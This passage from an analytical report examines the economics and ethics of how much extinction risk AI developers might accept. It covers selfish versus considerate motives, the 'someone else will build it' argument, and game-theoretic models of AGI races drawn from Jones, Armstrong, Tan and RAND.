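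### Riches and longer life

A selfish developer might also want to launch to get rich. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. The paper, published two years before the one on safety spending, treats the risk as something nobody can reduce.

In the first of its two models, AI makes consumption grow by *g* a year but brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

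δ × *v* < *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for an average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the left side is 12%, and they should never switch it on.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and less need for extra money. How long they should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Jones also tries a standard assumption under which satisfaction levels off towards a maximum. The AI then runs for four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and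 the total risk is 4%.

In the second model, extinction is a one-off risk at launch, and AI may also help people live longer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when satisfaction levels off at a moderate or a faster rate.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Moderate levelling off | Faster levelling off |
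|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even infinite riches justify only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy them. Longer life has no such limit in the model. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change the chance of being alive next year. It makes sense to risk some years of life to gain more.

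Jones expects rich people to be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards, since they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. This should make the heads of AI companies fairly cautious. But great wealth doesn't weaken the wish for a longer life, so a billionaire developer may still be easily tempted by the chance to live another century. Even if extra consumption were worth nothing to someone, halving their death rate would justify a risk of up to 25% in this model.

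These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until nobody can lower the risk further, and only then apply the calculation.

### A 55-year-old and a coin flip

Suppose a 55-year-old developer can launch AGI today with a 50% chance of killing everyone. If they decline, their successors will launch it in 70 years, when the risk will have fallen to 1% but the developer will almost certainly be dead.

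If the developer declines to launch, they can expect to live about 30 more years. If they launch, they have a 50% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages to 700. If all years count equally, they should launch, even if success would bring only a little over 60 years. With a 3% discount rate, the options are almost equal, with launching worth about 16.3 years and a natural life about 15.8.

Launching now, with a 50% chance of extinction, is far worse for humanity than waiting. If developers wait 70 years at a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and then launch at a 1% risk, humanity has a 92% chance of survival.

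The offer is artificial, though, because it leaves out every date in between. If the risk falls from 50% to 1% over the 70 years at a constant rate of about 5.6% a year, Binder's formula gives the best launch date for different people. The table assumes that each person's yearly chance of death stays the same while they wait and drops to zero after a successful launch.

| Whose survival the developer counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
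|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, at 80, with 9 years left | 11% | none | 50% |
| Their own, at 55, with 30 years left | 3.3% | 5 years | 37% |
| Their own, at 25, with 60 years left | 1.7% | 14 years | 23% |
| Every living person's, with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 9 years | 31% |
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 60 years | 1.8% |

Fear of death stops the 55-year-old from flipping the coin today, but they wait only five years before launching at a risk of more than one in three. The 80-year-old doesn't wait at all. Bostrom likewise concludes that old, ill or poor people who think only of themselves should prefer an earlier launch.

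In the fourth row, a developer who cares equally about every living person launches at a risk of 31%, between the selfish 25-year-old's 23% and the selfish 55-year-old's 37%. When success would mean a longer life for everyone, how much a developer cares about other living people matters less than one would expect. Whether they care what happens after everyone now alive is dead matters much more.

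Age is also a poor guide to people's views. Haggstrom is 58, so by this calculation an early launch should be in his interest, but he finds the case for rushing abhorrent.

Caring about one's children changes the answer only modestly. If the 55-year-old has a 20-year-old child with 65 years left, and values the child's survival as much as their own, they wait about nine years and launch at a risk of about 30%. The child would prefer a later launch than the parent would, but still wants to live for centuries. Caring about grandchildren who haven't been born yet makes a bigger difference, because they lose everything if humanity ends and little if the launch comes late.

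One commenter on Bostrom's paper reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to eleven years away. The delay lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, and people alive today can still expect about 1,000 years of life. The launch came at least four years later in every case the commenter tried. This is encouraging, because developers wouldn't have to be selfless to behave much more carefully, but they would have to give future people some weight, which a strictly selfish developer doesn't do.

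Jones's result for life-extending AI seems to point the other way. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, that extra weight raises the highest acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. But this again assumes that AI must be launched now or never. If humanity can wait for a safer launch, later generations can live longer without anyone taking a 91% risk.

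### Whether developers feel the risk

All these calculations assume that developers believe the risk is real and treat it as a threat to their own lives. *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives reasons to doubt this. Inventors have often been careless with their own safety. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers have grown used to discussing chances of catastrophe of 10 percent or more. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these researchers accept the arguments in the abstract without ever imagining their own friends and families dead. They admit this is a guess, but if they are right, fear of death won't restrain those researchers,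 however selfish they are.

A few developers may fear their own death and go ahead anyway. Elon Musk once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later founded an AI company. In 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen."

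## What makes a developer considerate

Fear of their own death makes selfish developers wait for a safer launch, but usually not for as long as would be best for humanity. Any further restraint has to come from outside pressure or from concern for other people. Philosophers have written little about considerateness, and most of their examples are small favours rather than decisions as large as cancelling a project worth billions.

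### Three kinds of considerateness

*Considerateness* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2011) starts with a stranger who holds a shop door so that it doesn't slam in your face, and a daughter who tidies the kitchen because she sees that her parent is very tired. A considerate act aims to improve someone else's wellbeing with little sacrifice to oneself. Ullmann-Margalit thinks considerateness is the minimum people owe one another in public. Psychologists study something similar called *social mindfulness*. UPEN, a network of British universities, describes it as everyday kindness to strangers that takes little or no sacrifice but matters greatly to the collective, such as wearing a face mask in a shop.

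Developers can do some considerate things with little sacrifice, such as warning another laboratory about a fault. But the person in charge would lose much of their career by cancelling the 1% model. Ullmann-Margalit worried that because considerate acts require little sacrifice, considerateness isn't one of the truly altruistic virtues, which all involve real sacrifice. Kristjánsson (2023), in *Considerateness Differentiated*, replies that virtue doesn't rise in strict proportion to sacrifice. Bill Gates would hardly notice the expense of a lavish street party, but throwing one would still be generous. By the same reasoning, giving up another billion would count in a billionaire developer's favour even though it wouldn't change how they live. An employee who would lose their job by objecting has a harder choice.

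Kristjánsson found only two earlier philosophical articles on considerateness, although 55.4% of the adults in a South Korean poll chose it as the most important virtue for a better society. He thinks the word covers three things. One is agreeableness, as when someone in an airport security queue lets a panting passenger go ahead. It requires almost no sacrifice and no particular feeling.

Another is practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters in a situation and weigh it properly. Kristjánsson imagines a friend with low self-esteem who asks what he thinks of her awful new dress. He weighs honesty against compassion and tells her that it is very unusual and she will stand out. The opposite of considerateness in this sense is an ill-considered decision, which is not necessarily unkind.

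The last is a full moral virtue. For example, at a businessman's seventieth birthday party, every speaker praises the son who is taking over the company and ignores the other son, a psychology researcher. This pains one guest, so he gives a speech about the neglected son. He acts deliberately to put something right, and he could overdo it by praising that son at the expense of the rest of the family.

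A developer can be agreeable to everyone they meet and still release the 1% model. They need practical wisdom to notice that people who have never heard of the project have a stake in it, but they could notice this and still not act on it. The moral virtue fits best, because it includes the motive and the willingness to speak up when nobody else in the room wants to. It also allows for excess, as when a developer is so anxious about a small danger that they withhold a technology that would save many lives. But the birthday guest risks little more than embarrassment, and none of these examples involves the serious personal loss that a considerate developer is expected to accept.

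Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt wrote *Considering Considerateness* (2017) for the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can. On their definition, people are considerate if the way they treat others is "notably guided by how they would like to be treated". The direct effect of friendliness is little more than a brief lift in someone's mood, but considerateness can have large indirect effects, because considerate people earn a good reputation and make a whole community more trusting. Where trust is low, people spend money on locks and alarms and avoid agreements they can't easily check.

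AI companies have a lot to gain from that kind of trust. If a company has always reported its own failures honestly, its rivals are more likely to believe it when it offers to pause. But trust takes time to build, and Schubert and colleagues accept that considerateness matters less to people who think the next few years matter most. A developer who expects AGI very soon might decide there isn't time to build that trust.

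### Motives that look similar

Altruists can be inconsiderate. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a charity that shows donors only the favourable evidence about its work, to raise more money for a good cause. Similarly, an altruistic developer who cares little about what people would want to know might hide a worrying test result to get a life-saving medicine to them sooner.

Prudence is concern for oneself. To separate it from considerateness, suppose the developer had a bunker in which they and their family were certain to survive in comfort. A merely prudent developer would then have no reason to hold back, but a considerate one would have almost as much reason as before, because nearly all of the loss that worried them would fall on other people.

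Concern for reputation is harder to tell apart from considerateness. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith (1759) distinguished the love of praise from the love of praise-worthiness, the wish to deserve praise whether or not it comes. A developer who wants only praise will be careful when journalists are watching. Smith thought that most people have both motives, and that they often can't tell how much each one moves them and outsiders almost never can. Critics therefore attribute a person's good conduct to vanity and friends to honour. People make the same two guesses about AI companies that publish warnings about their own products.

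A developer who does only what the law requires will do nothing about a danger that lawmakers haven't thought of yet. But considerate people have reasons to obey even arbitrary rules. Kristjánsson points out that stopping at a red light isn't moral in itself, but driving through one is wrong once everyone relies on the rule. The same would apply to an agreed limit on the size of AI models, even if the exact number were arbitrary.

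### How much concern would stop a launch

Suppose a developer whose weight on others is *w* will gain *G* from a launch that adds *p* to the risk of extinction. They launch if

*G* > *p* × (own loss + *w* × everyone else's loss)

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion from a launch that adds a 1% risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the developer's own expected loss is $100,000 and everyone else's is $800 trillion, as in the earlier table. The developer's own loss is small enough to ignore, so the break-even weight on others' losses is roughly $1 billion divided by $800 trillion, or one in 800,000. A developer who gives others' losses more weight than that won't launch. If strangers' lives are valued at $1 million each, the break-even weight is one in 80,000.

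A developer who launches at a weight below one in 800,000 values their own life more than the lives of 800,000 strangers combined, which few people would admit to. The next table instead gives the highest added risk that different developers would accept for the same $1 billion.

| Weight on others | Highest added risk accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
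| 1 in a million | 1 in 80 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 8 |
| 0 | any risk |

The bottom row ignores the fear of certain death, so the other rows are more useful. Someone who gives $5,000 to a charity, believing it will save one life, has a weight of at least one in 2,000, because they paid $5,000 to prevent a $10 million loss to a stranger. That is 400 times the weight needed to stop the launch. If this person launches anyway, the reason must be something other than selfishness.

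The donor may believe their own launch adds very little risk, perhaps because others would launch something similar anyway. If they think it adds only a thousandth of a percentage point, the break-even weight rises to one in 800, and they might well launch.

A developer may also expect enormous benefits for other people, which the formula leaves out. If the launch would bring strangers $400 trillion in benefits, their net loss halves and the break-even weight doubles to one in 400,000, which is still tiny. But if the benefits exceed $800 trillion, even a developer with a weight of 1 will launch, and the more they care about others, the keener they will be. Someone who expects AI to end poverty and disease could easily believe in benefits of that size.

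So a developer who goes ahead at these stakes must be almost completely selfish, or believe that the added risk is tiny or the benefits to others are vast. This assumes that the developer does the calculation and multiplies their concern for one stranger by eight billion.

### Whether concern grows with numbers

Grace remarks on the AI Impacts page that people give strangers little weight. This only slightly weakens the formula, since even a weight of a thousandth would be more than enough to stop the launch. It would be a bigger problem for the formula if people's concern hardly grew with the number of strangers.

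*One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) tested this in an experiment that resembles a developer's choice. One person, the decider, chose whether to provide a good that benefited either the decider or one other participant, while a group of payers, whose number varied, bore the cost. Deciders kept providing the good even when there were so many payers that the total cost far exceeded the benefit, whether or not they gained from it themselves.

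Selfishness doesn't explain this result. In an earlier version of the study, the average decider cared about everyone involved and about efficiency, but gave a large group about the same weight as a small one. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *One, two, many* (2016), up to two thirds of people behaved this way.

If developers do the same, the break-even weight means very little. At a 1% risk, each life adds $100,000 to the expected loss, so it takes 10,000 lives to offset a gain of $1 billion. A developer who valued every stranger's life as much as their own could still launch if their concern stopped growing at a few thousand people. But the experiment was very different from a decision that risks extinction. The payers lost only money, and people may well think harder about a catastrophe than about a laboratory game.

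Many studies of charity, where lives are at stake, suggest that people's concern does not keep growing with the number of victims. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that compassion may begin to decline with the second person in danger. *Morality in the anthropocene* (2024), a review, cites evidence that people will give roughly the same amount to help 2,000 victims as 200,000. However, *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) failed to find that appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many. This casts doubt on the claim that compassion shrinks as numbers rise, but it is not reassuring about extinction, because people whose concern grew with numbers would respond more strongly to appeals about many.

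Västfjäll and colleagues also report a more hopeful result. Compassion no longer faded when they described several lives as something closer to a single whole. Speaking of "humanity" may have the same effect when people think about extinction. But Grace's decision-maker already thinks of humanity as a whole and still releases the model.

Long before anyone ran experiments on this problem, Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has destroyed China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, and goes back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep, but he will "snore with the most profound security" over the ruin of a hundred million strangers. Smith then asked whether such a man would sacrifice those strangers to save his finger, and answered that no villain had ever been capable of it. He thought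 benevolence was too weak to explain this, and that people are stopped by conscience, through which they recognize that they are only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it.

If Smith is right, weak feelings about large numbers of deaths needn't lead to reckless acts. But a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not far from Smith's hundred million, and Grace's decision-maker accepts that risk for the sake of a career. This may be because the deaths are uncertain. People who would be horrified to kill 80 million strangers for certain can tell themselves, correctly, that a launch with a 1% risk will probably kill nobody. Conscience may also restrain people less when a whole team shares the decision.

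### Six marks of a considerate developer

Nobody can directly observe how much weight a developer gives to others, but some of the developer's conduct gives clues. The six signs below are this report's own synthesis, not an established test.

1. They count the interests of everyone the technology could harm, not only those of their customers.
2. They spend time and money finding out how large the risk is.
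3. They seek the consent of the people they put at risk.
4. They are open about what they find, including what counts against them.
5. They stop when the risk is too high, even if it costs them a lot.
6. They accept the judgement of outsiders who don't share in the gain.

People differ widely in whose interests they count. *Bounded Morality* (2026) calls this *moral breadth* and describes a questionnaire, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures how far people extend moral concern to outsiders, animals, ecosystems and future generations. A developer's spending is probably better evidence of their moral breadth than their answers to a questionnaire. If a company's safety tests cover only harm to its own users, strangers don't count for much in its decisions.

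Sharing the benefits of a technology is different from limiting its risks. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that advanced technology should benefit everyone. They appeal to human rights, beneficence, the accident of where people are born, economic justice, and the fact that inventors build on knowledge from all over the world. A developer could accept all these arguments, give everyone free access to its technology, and still expose them to a danger they never agreed to.

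Consent is on the list because a launch can wrong people even when its benefits outweigh its harms. Smith held that nobody may harm another person for their own benefit, even if they would gain more than the other person would lose. For example, a poor man may not steal from a rich man, however much more he needs the money. Developers can't get consent from all eight billion people, and some would refuse any risk at all. Schubert and colleagues discuss a similar problem, a worker who demands complete silence in a shared office, and conclude that others usually needn't satisfy unreasonable preferences. Vetoing any risk above zero might be unreasonable in the same way, but objecting to a 1% chance of being killed hardly is. A vote or a decision by elected governments would be an imperfect way to seek consent, but better than not seeking it.

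Schubert and colleagues think openness requires more than avoiding falsehoods, and that people should also clearly state the important arguments against their own views. For a developer, this means publishing bad test results along with good ones. But when a result could help someone cause harm, it is more considerate to tell a few trusted reviewers than to tell everyone. The Australian scientists who made a deadlier mousepox virus published their work, which may have helped anyone who wanted to do the same to smallpox.

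The most convincing sign that a developer is considerate is that it stops work on a product when stopping is against its own interests, because this is the hardest sign to fake. Stopping proves little if the product was going to fail anyway, or if the developer expects the good publicity to be worth more than the lost sales.

Smith thought that people can compare their own interests fairly with a stranger's only by looking at both through the eyes of a third person who has no connection to either. Because this spectator is imaginary, a developer with a billion dollars at stake may easily imagine one who agrees with them. A real outsider with the power to say no is a safer judge. But outsiders are not much better than an imaginary spectator if the developer chooses them, pays them and can ignore them.

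### Three hard cases

A developer could love humanity, put their own money into the project, plan to give the technology away, and feel sure that it is harmless without ever measuring the risk. In Kristjánsson's terms, this developer is ill-considered rather than inconsiderate, but their sincerity doesn't protect anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in their If Anyone Builds It supplement that Isaac Newton made himself ill and partly insane with mercury during decades of fruitless alchemy.

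The formula gives a reason to doubt that such a developer cares as much as they think. Suppose their weight on others is one in 1,000, and they believe there is a 99.9% chance that the launch is harmless and a 0.1% chance that it carries a 1% risk of extinction. A 1% risk would feel to them like an $800 billion loss, so a 0.1% chance of it feels like an $800 million loss. That is less than their $1 billion gain, so without more information they would launch. But a test that could settle the question would be worth almost $800 million to them, because they could cancel if the risk were real and launch if it weren't.

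The same test is worth nothing to a developer with a weight of 0, since they would launch regardless of the result. One would therefore expect somebody who doesn't care about strangers at all to refuse to measure the risk. The kind developer has an excuse for refusing only if they are virtually certain that there is no danger, and it is hard to be that certain about a new technology without testing it.

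A selfish developer who is careful because it is profitable looks much better on most of the marks. Suppose customers will pay an extra $120 million for a system that outsiders have checked, and the checks and repairs cost $100 million. To earn the extra $20 million, the developer tests thoroughly, publishes the results and lets the outsiders in. Strangers are safer than they would be with the kind developer, and they have little reason to mind that the motive is profit.

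A selfish developer drops a repair if customers lose interest in paying for it, or if it would protect only people who don't buy the product. The way to tell a selfish developer from a considerate one is therefore to look at cases where care lost money. If there are none, nobody can tell. Even a loss isn't conclusive, because a good reputation can earn the money back years later.

The last developer cares only about future generations, and is the most careful of the three about extinction. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that even someone who cares only about the far future should want to make the risk of extinction negligible first. In the earlier 70-year example, the best plan for humanity's survival was to wait 60 years.

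They still fail the first mark, because a developer can be very good at avoiding extinction without being considerate to people alive today. Most of those people would die during the 60 years, including many whom the technology might have saved, and this developer wouldn't count their deaths as a loss. They would also accept a disaster that killed half the people now living if it made humanity's distant future slightly safer.

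A developer's caution also depends on how likely they think humanity is to die out from other causes. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) compares a selfish individual, a family dynasty and a planner for the whole of society. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but having children doesn't protect against extinction, so a higher risk of extinction makes all three more impatient. In Binder's model, a developer who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of dying out from other causes each year should launch at the same 9% risk as a selfish developer who fears only their own death.

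It also matters who developers think the future generations will be. If they expect AI systems to be humanity's worthy successors, they may not see human extinction as a loss. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors. They think that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin these hopes for the future and kill people who are alive now. Developers who are confident that the successors would flourish wouldn't be moved by the first point, but the second could still move them unless they give living people no weight.

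## Why competition can make caring developers take the same risks

A developer who cares enough about strangers to cancel the 1% model may still release it if a rival is about to release something just as dangerous. Cancelling would damage their career, and everyone would face much the same risk anyway. The thought "if I don't build it, someone else will" can therefore persuade people who aren't selfish, because it lowers their estimate of the risk they would add without changing how much they care about others.

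Suppose the developer's own system has a launch risk *r*. If they hold back, a rival launches with probability *q*, and the rival's system has a launch risk *R*. Suppose also that only the first launch matters, because it either kills everyone or makes later launches safe. The added risk is then

*r* − *q* × *R*

If both systems carry a 1% risk and the rival is 90% likely to launch, the developer adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk by launching. The table shows how much weight the developer must give to others before it would forgo a launch worth $1 billion to itself, with lives valued at $10 million as before.

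| Chance that a rival launches anyway | Added risk | Weight on others needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001% | 1 in 80 |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001% | even full weight is not enough |

In the bottom row, someone who values every stranger's life as much as their own still launches. But nobody can be that sure of what a rival will do. At 99% confidence, the charity donor with a weight of one in 2,000 would still not launch. So the argument excuses caring developers less often than it might seem, at least if the rival's system is no more dangerous than their own and their concern grows with the number of people at risk.

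The argument is much stronger if the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's risk is 2% and the developer's is 1%, launching adds no risk when the rival is 50% likely to launch, and reduces risk when the rival is more likely than that to launch. In that case, the more the developer cares about other people, the more eager the developer will be to launch.

The timing of the rival's launch also matters. Suppose the rival is certain to launch a year later, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth in that year. Holding back then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%. To a developer who puts full weight on others, that reduction is worth $80 trillion, minus whatever the world loses by waiting a year for the benefits. Competition removes this reason to hold back only if the rival would launch about as soon and at least as dangerously.

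### The view from inside a company

The argument is most plausible for people with the least influence. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If this person quits, OpenAI probably destroys the world anyway, and if OpenAI shut down, Google would do it instead. If they stay, they earn a six- or seven-figure salary and may share in the winning team's power and fame. Each researcher therefore has a reason to stay, even though together they are building the technology they fear.

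The researcher may be right that their own resignation wouldn't stop the project. Suppose a project would collapse if 300 of its 1,000 researchers left. One resignation makes the difference only if exactly 299 others also leave, which is unlikely. But the staff still have influence as a group, because any 300 of them could end the project if they could agree to leave together.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation has some truth but is overstated, and they don't believe it is the main reason most AI companies keep going. They also doubt that everyone who offers it is sincere, because people who thought that both their own launch and their rival's would be terrible would at least bring up the idea of a treaty. That seems a fair test, though a sincere person could fail it because they doubt a treaty would work.

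### When the argument is false, and when it makes itself true

The probability *q* is the rival's chance of launching if the developer holds back. Developers can easily overestimate it by looking at how hard the rival is working now, since the rival may be working hard out of fear of them. If restraint would lower the rival's chance of launching from 95% to 60%, the developer's added risk is 0.4%, eight times what it would be if the rival's chance stayed at 95%.

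*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no state or company is certain to race, and that one that refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. The paper takes no position on how to respond to an opponent that would race regardless. It also denies that a race to AGI was under way in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. Those observations could soon be out of date. They are also better evidence about governments than about companies, which can race each other without government help.

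The belief that others will build the technology anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Two laboratories might each be glad to stop if the other did. But each sees the other hiring engineers and buying chips, concludes that the other will never stop, and hires more engineers. Both predictions come true, though both laboratories would have stopped if they had expected restraint from each other. New entrants reinforce the belief by adding more rivals. Elon Musk, whose company is now one of those rivals, said in 2025 that he had stopped holding back because he realised AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and he would rather take part than watch.

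### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety competing teams would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

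A team can overtake much more skilled rivals by taking risks if *μ* is small, but it gains little by cutting safety if *μ* is large, because skill then mostly determines who wins.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

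Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team prefers its own success by *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added a percentage point of risk for nothing. The gain and the loss are equal when

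*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Both would be better off choosing full safety, since each would still win half the time and there would be no risk of disaster. But if one team took every precaution, the other could do better by taking fewer.

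The next table uses formulas from the same paper to find the chance of disaster in similar cases, all with a *μ* of 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

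Adding teams raises the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If *μ* is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take chances in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety precautions to stay in front. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the case where teams know nothing about capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers today can test one another's released models,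 so they are somewhat further to the right in the table, where teams know more.

Enmity is different from selfishness. A selfish developer who owns shares in a rival might hardly mind losing to it, while a developer who cares deeply about humanity but thinks the rival would use AI to build a dictatorship might have an enmity close to 1. The number of deaths doesn't matter in this model, because multiplying all the payoffs by eight billion leaves every choice the same. Caring developers would stop racing if they agreed that it doesn't much matter which of them succeeds.

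The teams in this model cannot stop, which makes it more pessimistic than it might be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a more recent model to examine when firms would be better off if nobody reached AGI. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed stock of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

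### A catastrophe that cancels out

The finance researcher David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, isolates this reasoning in a model of two players who are both close to deploying AGI. If the system turns out to be safe, which happens with probability *π*, the first to deploy gains its whole value *V*. Deployment costs *I*. If the system isn't safe, both players suffer a loss *D*. In the simplest version the second player gets none of the prize, so their expected payoffs are

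first to deploy: *πV* − *I* − (1 − *π*)*D*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A player prefers to go first if the top line is larger than the bottom one. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and the player deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. The size of *D* therefore doesn't affect the decision, even if the catastrophe is human extinction.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system is safe, deployment costs $90 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $9 trillion. Then it pays to go first if AGI is worth more than $100 billion. But if the alternative to deploying were a world without AGI, a player would want AGI to be worth at least $1.1 trillion, because deploying carries an expected loss of $900 billion from catastrophe. For the two players together, the threshold is $2.1 trillion.

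Tan calls the range of AGI values between $100 billion and $1.1 trillion the *suicide region*. If AGI is worth $500 billion, going first has an expected value of minus $540 billion, but a rational player does it anyway because going second is worth minus $900 billion. A worse catastrophe doesn't deter them. If it would cost each player $18 trillion, they would still deploy once AGI is worth $100 billion, and the upper end of the suicide region would rise to $2.1 trillion.

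Tan doesn't consider players who care about each other, but they are easy to add. Let each player count the other's gains and losses with a weight *w*. The advantage of going first becomes

(1 − *w*) × (*πV* − *I*)

At $500 billion, a selfish player gains $360 billion by going first and a considerate player with a weight of 0.9 gains $36 billion, but both deploy at the same threshold. Only a player with a weight of 1 has no reason to hurry, because they don't mind which of the two gets the prize. Adding the deaths of eight billion bystanders doesn't change this, since they die in both cases.

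If the players think they differ in how safe they are, caring can make matters worse. Suppose a player believes its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89%. Going first also prevents one percentage point of risk, worth $90 billion, which covers the cost of deployment. The player would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium*. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of extinction have the most reason to rush. If the player is right about its rival, going first does lower the risk. But two rivals can easily each believe they are the safer one, when at most one of them can be right.

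This argument depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the other is certain to deploy, with the same chance of disaster. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Because the country can avoid catastrophe by waiting, the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares the two choices, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

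Tan sees support for the model in the fact that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of the risks. This is weak evidence, since the same thing would have happened if the people in charge hadn't believed the researchers. The model also predicts that a smaller AI disaster wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This prediction could be wrong if the disaster convinced each side that the other was now afraid to deploy.

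### When restraint can hold

A shared catastrophe has the opposite effect in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by moving resources away from managing the risks. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than a half, of being first.

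When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), but it also incurs the shared cost *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, the better chance of winning is worth 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff with these values, first for a shared cost of 10 and then for 30.

| This country's choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
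|---|---|---|
| Baseline, cost 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, cost 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline, cost 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, cost 30 | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each have got 60 by staying at the baseline. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting but both would prefer mutual restraint. At a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to stay at the baseline does best to stay there too, because 60 is better than 50. Mutual restraint is now a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

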